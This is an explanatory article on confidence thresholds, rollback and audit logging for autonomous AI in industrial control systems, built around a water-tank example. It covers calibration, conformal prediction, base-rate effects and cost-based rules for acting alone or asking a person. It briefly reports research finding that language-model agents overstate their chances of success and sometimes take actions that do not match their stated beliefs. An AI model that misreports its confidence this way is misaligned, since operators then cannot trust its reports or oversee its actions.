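# Confidence thresholds, rollback and audit logging for autonomous AI actions in industrial control systems

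## Industrial control systems and the actions an AI can take in them

An industrial control system consists of the sensors, controllers and software that run a physical process, such as water treatment, oil refining, manufacturing or power supply. These systems are the core of operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical processes, as distinct from the information technology (IT) that handles a company's email and accounts. For most of their history, industrial control systems have followed rules that engineers wrote in advance. In the 2020s, some operators began to connect AI systems that learn from data and can take autonomous actions, which are changes to the process, the network or the configuration that no person approves first.

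An operator who lets an AI act autonomously has to decide how confident it must be. Many AI systems attach a numerical confidence score to each judgement, and the threshold is the score above which the AI may carry out a given class of action on its own. Some of those actions will be wrong, so the operator also needs rollback, a way to return settings, software or network access to their previous state. The third requirement is an audit record, the stored evidence from which an outsider can reconstruct what the AI did, on what grounds and under whose authority. The threshold, rollback and audit record all depend on the equipment the AI can reach.

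### A water tank, level by level

For example, a town might store its drinking water in a tank on a hill, six metres deep, which a pump fills from the treatment works below and which supplies the town by gravity. Control engineers usually sort the equipment around such a process into levels using the Purdue model, which dates from work at Purdue University in the early 1990s. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), a joint guide by the American and Australian cyber security agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and seven partners, uses a version that runs from level 0 to level 5.

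Level 0 holds the field devices, which are sensors that measure the physical process and actuators that move something in it. The actuator for the tank is the pump. A pressure sensor at the bottom of the tank measures the weight of the water above and converts it to an electric current. By a common convention, the current is 4 milliamperes when the tank is empty and 20 when it is full, so 12 means three metres of water. Because an empty tank still produces 4 milliamperes, a current of zero means a broken wire.

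The programmable logic controller (PLC), at level 1, is a small, rugged computer. Many times a second, it reads the sensor, runs a short program and switches the pump on or off if needed. The program keeps the water near a setpoint, or target value, of four metres. It starts the pump when the level falls to 3.5 metres and stops it when the level reaches 4.5. The setpoint is a number in the program, and the control logic is the rule that compares the sensor reading with that number.

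Level 2 is supervision. A supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system gathers readings from many controllers, often over long distances, and a human-machine interface displays them on a screen where an operator can enter a new setpoint. Refineries and chemical plants mostly use a distributed control system for the same job. Level 3 covers the whole site and includes the historian, a database that stores years of readings used to train many AI models. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks.

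A safety instrumented system is separate from this chain. When the process reaches a dangerous limit, the system brings it to a safe state, a condition in which the plant can stay without causing harm. In a refinery, it has its own sensors, logic and valves. A water tank may have only a float switch near the rim that cuts power to the pump. The switch still works if the level sensor, the PLC and everything above them fail together, and the refinery's system is independent in the same way.

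AI can be used at any level. CISA and ASD's ACSC give examples for each, from small pre-trained models inside a PLC that spot anomalies or help keep a known safe state, to autonomous network defence at levels 4 and 5. They place most large language models, the technology behind chatbots, on the business side, and most predictive models trained on sensor data in levels 0 to 3.

### Four kinds of action

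The mildest action an AI can take on the tank is changing a setpoint. If it expects a hot evening, it raises the target level from 4 metres to 4.6, and the PLC runs the pump under its usual rules. Some systems switch the pump or position a valve directly, which leaves less conventional control to limit the effect of a bad decision.

An AI that defends the network monitors data traffic rather than the water. When it detects what looks like an intruder, it can isolate a machine, block a connection or reset a password. In an office, a mistake usually means some lost work, but at the tank the AI may isolate the machine that shows operators the water level, leaving them unable to see the level while water continues to flow.

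Changing control logic or configuration is a more fundamental action, because the change stays in force and affects every later decision the controller makes, including decisions in conditions that nobody had in mind when the AI made the change. For instance, the AI might rewrite a rule so that the PLC takes its reading from a second level sensor, or alter the range over which the first one reports. *Agentic AI in OT* (Krans and Idzikowski, 2026), written by two employees of a company that builds and integrates control systems, presents an agent that updates control logic in real time without a person as a distant goal, the last stage of a slow progression.

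Shutting equipment down is often the cautious choice, but it can create other hazards. Stopping the pump that fills a town's water tank protects only against overflow. The town keeps using water, and the tank is empty by the next day. An abrupt stop can also send a pressure surge down the pipe. In a large chemical plant, shutdown and restart are among the riskier periods of operation.

### Advice, alarms and fixed rules

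Many industrial AI systems do none of these things. At its plants in Marl and Antwerp, the chemical company Evonik uses models trained on more than a million simulated operating scenarios. They calculate within seconds which way of running the plant saves the most energy, and a dashboard shows the result to the operators, who make the final decision. Although the models only advise, steam consumption per unit of product fell by around six percent in the first applications. An alarm does even less, since it draws a person's attention to a condition without proposing a response.

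Conventional automation is harder to separate from autonomous action because it also acts without human approval. A protective relay on a power line, for example, measures the current and opens a circuit breaker when the current stays above a set value for a set time. It acts within a fraction of a second, too fast for anyone to approve. The Stuttgart doctoral dissertation *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (Xia, 2026) distinguishes the two by how they determine their actions. An automaton follows predefined logic in a closed and predictable environment, while an autonomous system interprets its context at runtime and adjusts its behaviour to reach an objective in partly unpredictable conditions.

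Whether a system learns affects how an operator comes to trust it. An engineer can calculate from a relay's settings the current at which it will trip, and can check the answer with a test current. No such calculation covers every input a learned model may receive, so the operator has to rely on the model's measured accuracy and confidence scores. The US statutory definition of AI, which CISA and ASD's ACSC adopt, includes even ladder logic, the diagram-like language in which engineers program many PLCs, as a form of AI that does not learn. The agencies aim their advice mainly at systems that do learn.

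### False-positive and missed actions

A false-positive action is one the AI takes because it wrongly judged that it was needed. A missed action is one that was needed but that the AI did not take. Both can cause physical harm at the tank, whatever the type of action.

| Action | If the AI takes it wrongly | If it was needed and the AI misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the setpoint before a hot evening | Water stands longer in the tank and its chlorine decays | The tank runs low and pressure in the town drops |
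| Block a suspicious computer from the PLC | Operators lose remote control of the pump | An intruder sets the stop level above the rim and the tank overflows |
| Switch the PLC to the second level sensor | The pump follows the worse of two sensors | The pump keeps following a faulty sensor |
| Stop the pump | The tank drains, and low pressure lets dirty groundwater into leaking pipes | The tank overflows and washes out the ground below it |

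The tank's size and flow rates determine how much time there is to notice an error. Suppose the tank has a floor of 200 square metres, the pump delivers 100 cubic metres an hour and the town uses 60. If the level sensor sticks at 3.4 metres, the PLC keeps the pump running because the reading is below 3.5. The water rises 20 centimetres an hour and reaches the rim after thirteen hours. An AI that compared inflow with outflow could detect that the reading should be rising. If it misses this, only the float switch is left to prevent an overflow. If instead the sensor is working but the AI concludes that it has stuck and stops the pump, the level falls 30 centimetres an hour, and a tank that stood at four metres is empty after a little over thirteen hours.

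So neither action nor inaction is a safe default here. The tank allows thirteen hours, which is enough time to telephone somebody, but power grids and chemical reactors can allow seconds or less. Mistaken warnings also do harm, even when the AI changes nothing. CISA and ASD's ACSC list alarm errors among the risks of AI in OT because they can cause unnecessary downtime, distract operators and lead to further human error.

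### AI on live processes in 2025 and 2026

K-water, South Korea's state water company, has set up AI water treatment at 43 plants, according to *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant*, a presentation by one of its staff (Shin, 2025). The system controls the opening of inlet valves, the doses of chlorine, ozone and coagulant (a chemical that makes dirt particles clump), the speed of the mixers, and the schedules for filters and sludge collectors. K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant* also lists pump switching.

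In chemical dosing, sensors measure the temperature, acidity, cloudiness and electrical conductivity of the incoming water. The AI assigns the water to one of ten types, and a regression model predicts the right dose, with separate models for conditions such as heavy rain or excessive algae. The equipment then applies the dose and adjusts it as new readings arrive. The AI repeats its analysis every one to five minutes, whereas operators working from laboratory tests and reference tables took more than half an hour to respond to a sudden change, according to Shin. In the same plants, the AI systems that detect failing motors by sound and monitor the cameras only raise alarms.

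The models are simple, well-known types, such as random forests and nearest-neighbour methods, and are trained on one to three years of operating data, which covers few storms. Yet Blue Dot Network's *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant*, a case study from an infrastructure certification scheme, singles out heavy rainfall as the situation in which the pilot plant no longer relies on manual intervention. K-water reports a cut of more than 4% in chemical costs, while Blue Dot Network reports a 14% cut in chemical use at Hwaseong. In October 2026 K-water announced a contract to bring the system to a Hanoi plant that can produce 300,000 cubic metres a day, where it will predict and control coagulant and chlorine doses (주, 2026, *수자원공사, 베트남에 제2호 AI 정수장 기술 수출…하노이 송둥정수장 도입*).

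The public account of AI control at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia comes from the supplier, Yokogawa. Yokogawa (2025) announced that several coordinated AI agents directly control acid gas removal there, the step that uses a solvent called amine to strip hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from raw gas. The agents learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning) in a simulator of the plant. Yokogawa introduced them in three phases and integrated them with the existing control system to preserve its safety functions. It reported initial reductions of 10 to 15% in amine and steam use and about 5% in power use, with far fewer manual interventions, but a detailed evaluation was still under way. Yokogawa did not list the valves or setpoints that the agents may change.

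Even less is public about the petrochemical complex at Ruwais in Abu Dhabi, where Borouge International hosted a live proof of concept of a new Honeywell control platform. Honeywell (2026) describes AI agents that act on the operator's behalf to resolve process abnormalities. In several pilots, the platform made its predictions an average of five to ten minutes before an alarm. Honeywell did not specify what the agents are allowed to change in that time.

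ENEOS began continuous autonomous operation of a crude oil distillation unit at its Kawasaki refinery in Japan in January 2024 (ENEOS, 2024). ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes the task as controlling 24 key factors and monitoring 930 sensors. The system adjusts 13 valves simultaneously, according to Indian Chemical News' *Eneos and PFN commences world’s first AI-based autonomous operation* (2024).

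Krans and Idzikowski wrote in July 2026 that most industrial deployments of AI agents still monitor and notify, while a person decides. Two months later, in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026), the head of the industrial security company Dragos, described AI as moving into the control loop, with early adopters exploring agents in battery, solar and wind farms and in mining. Dragos sells monitoring for such sites, so Lee has a reason to stress the speed of adoption. The two accounts are compatible. K-water's dosing models, which are narrow systems for one well-measured process, reached live control before general-purpose agents did. K-water, Yokogawa and Honeywell all publish efficiency gains, but in the accounts cited here none of them gives a confidence threshold or a count of wrong actions.

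### The joint guidance of December 2025

Governments have begun to advise on this. Nine agencies published the *Principles* on 3 December 2025. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote it with the AI security centre of the US National Security Agency, the FBI, and the national cyber security authorities of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is meant for owners and operators of critical infrastructure and covers machine learning, large language models and AI agents in OT, though the agencies note that it may also help with statistical models and rule-based automation. Throughout the document, "safety" means physical safety.

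The agencies set out four principles:

1. Understand AI: its particular risks in OT, such as drift (a model losing accuracy as the process or the data changes), how developers build it securely, and what staff must learn so as not to lose their manual skills.
2. Consider AI use in the OT domain: whether the plant needs AI at all or an established technology would do, who can see the plant's data, and what to demand of vendors.
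3. Establish AI governance and assurance frameworks: who answers for what, and testing away from production before any testing on the live plant.
4. Embed oversight and failsafe practices: monitoring, logging, and ways to bypass or replace the AI when it fails.

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and they write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. They ask for thresholds at which the plant falls back to non-AI systems but leave the figures to the operator. Their worked examples concern predictive maintenance, where the AI recommends and a person acts. The guidance covers the right questions for an operator with a system like K-water's, but the operator will have to set most of the numbers.

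### How threshold, rollback and record depend on each other

Suppose the tank's AI wrongly forecasts low demand and lowers the setpoint from four metres to two, which stops the pump. If an operator notices within the hour and restores the old value, the town loses 30 centimetres of reserve. Because that mistake is easy to reverse, the operator can let the AI change setpoints at moderate confidence, within fixed limits. Changing a setting can't restore soil that an overflow has washed away, so actions that could cause an overflow need a much higher confidence threshold or a person to decide.

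Restoring the old value requires a record of that value and of anything that has changed since. An operator may have moved the setpoint to 4.5 metres in the meantime for a good reason, and a careless rollback would undo that change. The confidence threshold also depends on this record, because only a history of judgements and outcomes can show whether the AI is right as often as its confidence suggests. That history has to include the times the AI stayed below the threshold and did nothing, or it will omit missed actions.

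Lee warns that too many industrial organisations cannot determine after an incident what happened, when or why, and that autonomous decisions add to what they cannot see. An engineer at such a plant would have to guess at the confidence threshold, and would not know for certain which settings to restore when reversing a wrong action.

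## What a confidence score measures and when it can be trusted

An operator needs to know what a confidence score measures before applying a threshold to it. Suppliers of industrial AI use "confidence" for at least five quantities, only some of which are probabilities, so a score of 0.9 from one product can mean something quite different from 0.9 from another.

### Five quantities called confidence

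An anomaly score measures how far the plant's readings are from a model's predictions. At the water tank, the model might predict the level from the pump's flow and the town's demand. The gap between the prediction and the reading is the residual. In *Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026), Shi, Xiang and colleagues scale residuals by how much they vary in normal operation, so a gap of ten centimetres raises the score more at a tank where the gap rarely exceeds two. The score has no upper limit and doesn't identify a cause. A stuck sensor, a burst main and a fire brigade filling its engines could all produce the same value. A supplier can rescale the score to run from 0 to 100, but it still isn't a probability.

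A classifier learns from labelled examples and gives a score to each class it knows, such as "pump fault" or "normal". A final step, called softmax, makes the scores positive and scales them to add up to one. The results look like probabilities, and training pushes them towards the true probabilities, but nothing guarantees that they match. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared a 5-layer image classifier from the 1990s with a 110-layer one from 2016. The older network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy, while the newer network was more accurate but had an average confidence well above its accuracy.

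Other systems estimate the probability of hidden states, conditions nobody observes directly, such as "the sensor has stuck" or "an intruder controls this workstation". They start with a probability for each state and update it by Bayes' rule as readings arrive. Say the tank's level sensor has a 1% chance of having stuck, and its reading then stays still for an hour while the pump runs. A stuck sensor always does this, while a working sensor does it perhaps one hour in 500, when demand happens to equal inflow. The probability that the sensor has stuck rises to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.002), or about 83%. The 83% is a real probability only if the 1% and one-in-500 figures are right and the list of possible states is complete.

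The spread of an ensemble is how much several models that a supplier has trained separately disagree. If five models forecast tonight's lowest tank level at between 3.1 and 3.3 metres, the spread is small. A range from 1.5 to 3.8 metres suggests the models learned little from their training data about nights like this one. Models with similar training make similar mistakes, so agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked three leading models to predict, before any work began, whether they would succeed at programming tasks. The three agreed on the outcome of 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

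A language model can also state its confidence as a number. It generates this number the same way it generates the rest of its text, and the number reflects human habits such as rounding. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), Michael, BenShushan and colleagues found that ordinary chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91% of their answers on one test, compared with 61% for models that reason at length before answering.

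### Calibration and expected calibration error

A confidence score is calibrated when it matches how often judgements with that score are right. For example, about 80 of every 100 judgements scored 0.8 should be right. Engineers can't check this from a single judgement, which is either right or wrong, so they group judgements with similar scores and compare each group's average score with the share that was right.

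Here are 100 invented judgements by an AI about whether the tank's level sensor is working, each of which a technician later checked:

| Average score in the group | Judgements | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 0.55 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

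ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of judgements in group m, n is the total, accₘ is the share of the group's judgements that were right and confₘ is their average score. For the table, ECE is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.10. The average score is 0.81 and 73 judgements were right, so the AI is overconfident by 0.08 overall. ECE is slightly larger because the AI was underconfident in the bottom group, and ECE adds that gap instead of subtracting it.

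If an operator lets this AI act only when its confidence is above 0.9, only the top row applies, and there the AI is right 80% of the time. That row's gap of 0.15 matters more to the operator than the average gap of 0.10. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues recommend looking at the largest gap, called the maximum calibration error.

A low ECE can also hide the errors that matter most. *Too Sure to Be Safe* (Li, Wang and Lu, 2026) tested classifiers that detect anomalies in computer logs. In one experiment, every version of the classifier was more than 99.9% accurate and had a tiny ECE, but average confidence on the few wrong judgements was 0.90 in the smallest version and nearly 0.99 in the largest. Across the detectors compared, overconfidence was worst on anomalies classed as normal. An AI defending a network would not act in such a case, and nobody would have a reason to check a judgement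 made with such high confidence.

Calibration also doesn't make a score informative. If an AI got 73 of 100 judgements right and scored every one at 0.73, its expected calibration error (ECE) would be zero, but the scores wouldn't help anyone decide which judgements to act on. Researchers use AUROC to measure how well scores separate right judgements from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right judgement has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. For anomaly detectors, AUROC compares the scores of attacks with those of normal readings.

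A score can separate attacks from normal readings well and still raise more false alarms than its threshold implies. Shi and colleagues compared two scoring rules on the same residuals from an industrial test facility, with alarm thresholds meant to flag 0.5% of normal readings. The rule with the higher AUROC (0.89 against 0.84) caught 72% of the attacks, compared with 38% for the other rule, but it flagged 2.19% of normal readings, compared with 0.51%. An operator who relied on the nominal rate would have had about four times as many false alarms as planned.

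### Recalibrating the scores

An engineer can often correct a score without retraining the model. The usual method for classifiers is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw outputs by a temperature T before the softmax step. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) gives the standard rule for fitting T, which is to choose the value that makes the observed outcomes most probable under the new scores.

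With two classes, a temperature of 2 replaces the odds with their square root. A score of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1, and the square root of 19 is about 4.4, so the new score is 0.81. For the sensor judgements in the table, the fitted temperature is about 2. It nearly closes the gap in the top group, but it lowers the middle score to 0.63 instead of the correct 0.70, and it lowers the bottom score to 0.53 when it should have risen to 0.60. The ECE falls from 0.10 to about 0.04. A single temperature can't do better, because it moves every score towards one half.

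Isotonic regression is more flexible. It maps the old scores to new ones with a step function that never falls as the old score rises, and fits the height of each step to the outcomes. In the table it would turn 0.95 into 0.80, 0.75 into 0.70 and 0.55 into 0.60. That would bring the ECE to zero on these 100 judgements, but it is little evidence of good calibration on new cases, because the steps were fitted to the same judgements. With little data, isotonic regression can fit chance patterns. Both methods need labelled cases that the model did not train on, and both assume that future cases will resemble them.

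Neither method improves the model's ability to distinguish correct outputs from incorrect ones. When Kaddour and colleagues recalibrated one model's predictions of its own success with Platt scaling, a close relative of temperature scaling, the ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.01. But this kind of recalibration doesn't change the order of the scores, so it couldn't improve the AUROC, which was only 0.58. Calibrated scores from such a model must mostly lie close to its overall success rate of 35%, so hardly any would pass a high threshold. An operator can still learn from this that the AI isn't ready to act alone.

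### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction doesn't try to correct the score. It puts a range around each prediction and guarantees how often the range will contain the truth, whatever model made the prediction. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, has four steps, which *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) sets out:

1. Split the past data into a training set and a calibration set.
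2. Train the model on the training set only.
3. Let the model predict each case in the calibration set, and sort the sizes of its errors.
4. For a new case, make a prediction and add a margin on both sides, equal to the error at position (1 − α)(n + 1) in the sorted list, rounded up. Here n is the number of calibration cases and α is the share of misses the operator will accept.

With 99 past forecasts of the tank's evening water level and an accepted miss rate of 10%, the margin is the 90th smallest error, because 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90. If that error was 12 centimetres and tonight's forecast is 3.40 metres, the range is 3.28 to 3.52 metres.

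The guarantee assumes that tonight is no different in kind from the 99 past evenings. Tonight's error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. The guarantee holds for any model, though a bad model produces wide ranges.

Conformal prediction needs exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the order of the cases would not change their joint probability. In plant data, the order matters. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) distinguishes two ways this breaks the assumption. Neighbouring readings depend on each other, so a forecast that was too high at noon is probably too high at one o'clock. The process also changes over time, for example when pumps wear or a new housing estate raises demand.

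Dependence between errors is the milder problem. In *Predictive inference for time series*, Barber and Pananjady (2025) simulated data in which each error shared causes with the errors shortly before it. The prediction ranges covered the truth less often than the intended 90%, and the shortfall was roughly proportional to t/n, where t is how far back the dependence reaches and n is the number of calibration points. They then proved bounds of this kind for a wide class of processes. If a tank's forecast errors persist for a few hours, ranges calibrated on a year of hourly data would lose very little coverage. But the paper's sharpest results are for stationary processes, whose statistical behaviour stays the same over time, and a long calibration record from a plant is likely to include periods when that behaviour changed.

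Even a valid guarantee is an average over all cases. If one day in ten is stormy, ranges that cover the true value on 95% of ordinary days and 45% of storm days still reach 90% overall. The permitted misses also add up when a system runs often. K-water's dosing AI repeats its analysis as often as once a minute, and at that rate a 90% guarantee would permit 144 misses a day.

### Language models and agents

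Michael and colleagues published their analysis plan before testing 11 language models on six sets of questions, including science trivia, law-school logic puzzles and reading comprehension. On average, the models stated 88% confidence but got 79% of the answers right. The gap between confidence and accuracy depended heavily on difficulty. In one set, the models were told a person's sex and that the person was at least a certain age. They had to guess the age at which the person would die and state the chance that the guess was within a given number of years. When the margin was one year, the stated chance was 34% and the true chance was 10%. When it was 20 years, the stated chance was 81% and the true chance was 92%.

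The models adjusted their confidence too little as the task became harder. The five reasoning models were much better calibrated on this set, with an average ECE of 0.04, compared with 0.15 for the six chat models. All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier. The comparison suggests that newer models may be fairly well calibrated on single questions.

Estimating confidence is harder for agents because they carry out many steps, act on the results, and must judge the whole course of action. Kaddour and colleagues gave three models 100 real programming tasks. After each attempt, a second copy of the same model inspected the finished work and estimated the chance that it was correct.

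| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Telling the reviewing copy to look for bugs, rather than only to judge whether the work was correct, reduced the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for the first model and from 0.37 to 0.24 for the third. With either instruction, an operator using a threshold of 0.7 would still have accepted a great deal of failed work. Based on other experiments, *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly treats agents' stated confidence as useful for ranking but not as a probability until someone recalibrates it.

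A confidence score's reliability also depends on when it is taken. In *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), five models answered difficult research questions by searching the web and gave a confidence figure at every step. At the end of a search, the figure separated right from wrong answers well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any other signal tested exceeded 0.60. The agents often abandoned one line of search for another, so their early confidence referred to a plan they later dropped. The paper's advice is to wait for the final figure and start again if it is low. That suits a web search, but an agent in a plant may already have moved valves by then.

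Training can improve calibration. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small model for stating a confidence that matched the eventual outcome of its tasks in a simulated household. The model's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. Most of the gain came from the model recognising at the outset which tasks it would fail. It remained much worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, an ability an operator would need to rely on to stop an agent midway.

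Multiplying the confidence scores of individual steps doesn't reliably give the chance that they all succeed, because the steps may depend on each other. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two steps whose outcomes depend on the same coin toss. Each has a calibrated confidence of 0.5, so the product is 0.25. If both steps succeed on heads and fail on tails, the true chance that both succeed is 0.5. If the second step instead succeeds only on tails, that chance is zero. For an agent that takes ten steps, each with a calibrated confidence of 0.9, the product is about 0.35, but the true chance that all ten succeed could be anywhere from 0 to 0.9.

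In experiments with four models and tasks of up to 50 steps, stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a count of the steps taken so far. The agents all worked on software, web searches, questions or simulated tasks. The results are a reason to distrust an untested confidence figure in a plant, but they don't show how large its error would be there.

### Why most alarms for rare events are false

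Intrusions are rare compared with harmless events on a network, and this limits what even an excellent detector can achieve. Consider one that catches 99% of intrusions and flags 0.1% of harmless events, on a network where one event in 100,000 is an intrusion. Ten million events include 100 intrusions, of which it catches 99. It also flags about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless events. The share of alarms that are right is

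99 / (99 + 10,000) ≈ 1%.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this argument to computer security. The fallacy is ignoring how rare the event is. In the example, catching every intrusion would barely help, because the 10,000 false alarms would remain. Reducing the false-positive rate to one in 100,000 would make about half the alarms correct. Axelsson doubted that detectors could reach such a rate while still catching most intrusions. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that researchers still had no clear idea how low the rate must be.

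A confidence score from a sound test can still mislead if the base rate of attacks is higher in the test data than on the operator's network. In one of the recordings that Shi and colleagues used, from a water treatment testbed called SWaT, attacks were under way in 12% of the test points. At that rate, more than 99% of the alarms from the detector in the example would be correct. A supplier could calibrate its score perfectly on such data, but an alarm scored at 0.99 would have about a 1% chance of being correct on the operator's network. Buyers should therefore ask for the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless events that the detector flags, and work out the share of correct alarms (the precision) from their own base rate.

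A second detector can help a great deal. If it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent, an alarm from both is right about 91% of the time. But two detectors that read the same traffic seldom make independent mistakes. Lin and colleagues note that when AI agents vote, perfectly correlated votes count as a single vote. A check from another source, such as asking the engineer whether he is logged in, may help more than a third detector.

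### Failed sensors, unfamiliar conditions and attackers

If the tank's level sensor sticks at 3.4 metres, every model that uses the reading without checking it will start from the wrong level. An ensemble won't reveal the problem, because all its members receive the same reading and may agree closely. Lin and colleagues describe the same failure in agents that misread a screen and then reason confidently from the mistake. They recommend estimating separately whether the agent has perceived the situation correctly and whether its decision is right given that perception. For the tank, the first estimate can come from a model of hidden states that includes "sensor stuck", or from an anomaly score that compares the level with the flows in and out.

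When a plant enters an operating mode that was absent from training, an anomaly score tends to rise even if nothing is wrong, because the readings are unusual. Shi and colleagues used SWaT training data to set thresholds that should have flagged 1% of normal readings. In the later test data, four of the five detectors flagged about 80% of normal readings, while the fifth, which uses rules derived from the process, flagged 1.3%. A classifier may instead give a high score to the wrong class, because its scores must add up to one across the classes it was trained on. K-water's models were trained on few storms, so a high score during a storm should be trusted less than the same score on a dry day, even if the average calibration is excellent.

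An attacker can make a confidence score less reliable by choosing the AI's inputs. Calibration describes how often the AI was right in past cases, but an intruder who has studied the detector will look for cases where it is wrong. The conformal guarantee then no longer applies either. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that manipulated data and models can lead AI to bypass safety measures.

Detectors that keep updating their baseline for normal behavior cope better with a changing plant, but they can also come to treat a long attack as normal. Shi and colleagues ranked each anomaly score against those from an earlier 12-hour window. In the SWaT data, a ten-hour attack filled most of that window and began to look normal, and the AUROC of three detectors fell by about 0.2. On data from a water distribution testbed, the same method raised the AUROC of those three detectors by 0.19 to 0.28. An operator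 can't know in advance which situation applies, which is one reason drift monitoring needs care.

### Confidence in the diagnosis and confidence in the action

Most of the scores above measure confidence in a diagnosis, such as "the level sensor has stuck" or "this workstation is compromised". But the threshold determines whether the AI acts, and a correct diagnosis can still lead to a useless or harmful action.

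Suppose the AI is 95% confident, and well calibrated, that the level sensor has stuck. It proposes switching the PLC to a second sensor, which is old and has a 20% chance of being faulty. The switch helps only if the first sensor has stuck and the second one works. If the two faults are independent, the chance of both is 0.95 × 0.8, or 76%. A 90% threshold on the diagnosis would allow the switch even though it would fail to help about one time in four.

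The AI could stop the pump instead. If the sensor stuck an hour ago at 3.4 metres, the tank is still twelve hours from overflowing, so even if the AI were certain that the sensor had stuck, it would have little reason to act before someone has looked. If the water were ten centimetres below the rim, the same diagnosis would justify stopping the pump immediately.

Lin and colleagues call the relevant quantity the intervention advantage, which is the expected benefit of intervening now minus the expected benefit of carrying on. It depends on the probability that the diagnosis is right, what the action does if the diagnosis is right or wrong, and whether the operator can still recover later. They add that researchers don't yet have a standard way to estimate it. Agents built on language models can also choose actions that don't match their stated beliefs, in which case a confidence score for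 the belief doesn't describe the action.

Operators can also check an AI's confidence in a diagnosis more easily than its confidence in an action. A technician can open the housing and see whether the sensor has stuck, but judging whether the switch helped requires an estimate of what would have happened in the tank without it. Operators will therefore usually gather evidence about the AI's diagnoses much faster than about its actions.

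## How to set the confidence threshold for acting alone

An operator can calculate the threshold from the cost of each kind of mistake. Suppose the AI at the water tank detects signs that the level sensor has stuck and the tank is about to overflow, and it can stop the pump. Let p be the probability that the tank is about to overflow. Let F be the cost of a false-positive action, which is the extra cost of stopping the pump when the tank is not about to overflow. Let M be the cost of a missed action, which is the extra cost of leaving the pump on when it is.

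Stopping the pump is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Leaving it on has an expected cost of p × M. Stopping is cheaper when (1 − p) × F < p × M, or

p > F / (F + M).

If a needless stop causes a loss of 100 and a missed stop causes a loss of 400, the threshold is 100 / (100 + 400) = 0.2. The AI should then stop the pump even when the sensor is probably fine, because an overflow is four times as bad as a needless stop. The unit doesn't matter, since doubling both losses leaves the threshold unchanged.

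Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the general form of this rule and warned against measuring costs from different baselines. If an overflow costs 500 in total, and stopping the pump costs 100 whether or not the sensor has stuck, then missing the danger costs 400 more than a timely stop, so M is 400. An operator who entered 500 would get a threshold of 0.17 instead of 0.2. Another easy mistake is to divide F by M instead of by F + M. An example in the documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, cites Elkan but gives a threshold of 1/5 for errors costing 1 and 5, while Elkan's formula gives 1/6.

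### Asking a person first

Most plants have a third option, which is to ask somebody. Let r be the cost of a review, mainly the person's time, and D the cost of the delay if the danger is real. Assume for now that the person always gives the right answer. Asking then has an expected cost of r + p × D. Comparing this with the other two options gives two thresholds:

- Act alone when p > (F − r) / (F + D).
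- Ask when p is below that but above r / (M − D).

Below both thresholds, the AI does nothing. In this example, F is still 100, M is still 400, and a review counts as a loss of 1. If the water is still hours from the rim, there might be a one in ten chance that the reviewer's answer comes too late, so D is a tenth of 400, or 40. The AI should then act alone when its confidence is above 99 / 140, or about 0.71, and ask when it is between 0.003 and 0.71. If the water is just below the rim and the answer would come too late three times in four, D is 300. The AI should then act alone above 99 / 400, or about 0.25, and ask between 0.01 and 0.25.

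| Probability that the danger is real | Do nothing | Stop the pump | Ask, D = 40 | Ask, D = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.4 | 99.9 | 1.04 | 1.3 |
| 0.1 | 40 | 90 | 5 | 31 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 50 | 21 | 151 |
| 0.8 | 320 | 20 | 33 | 241 |

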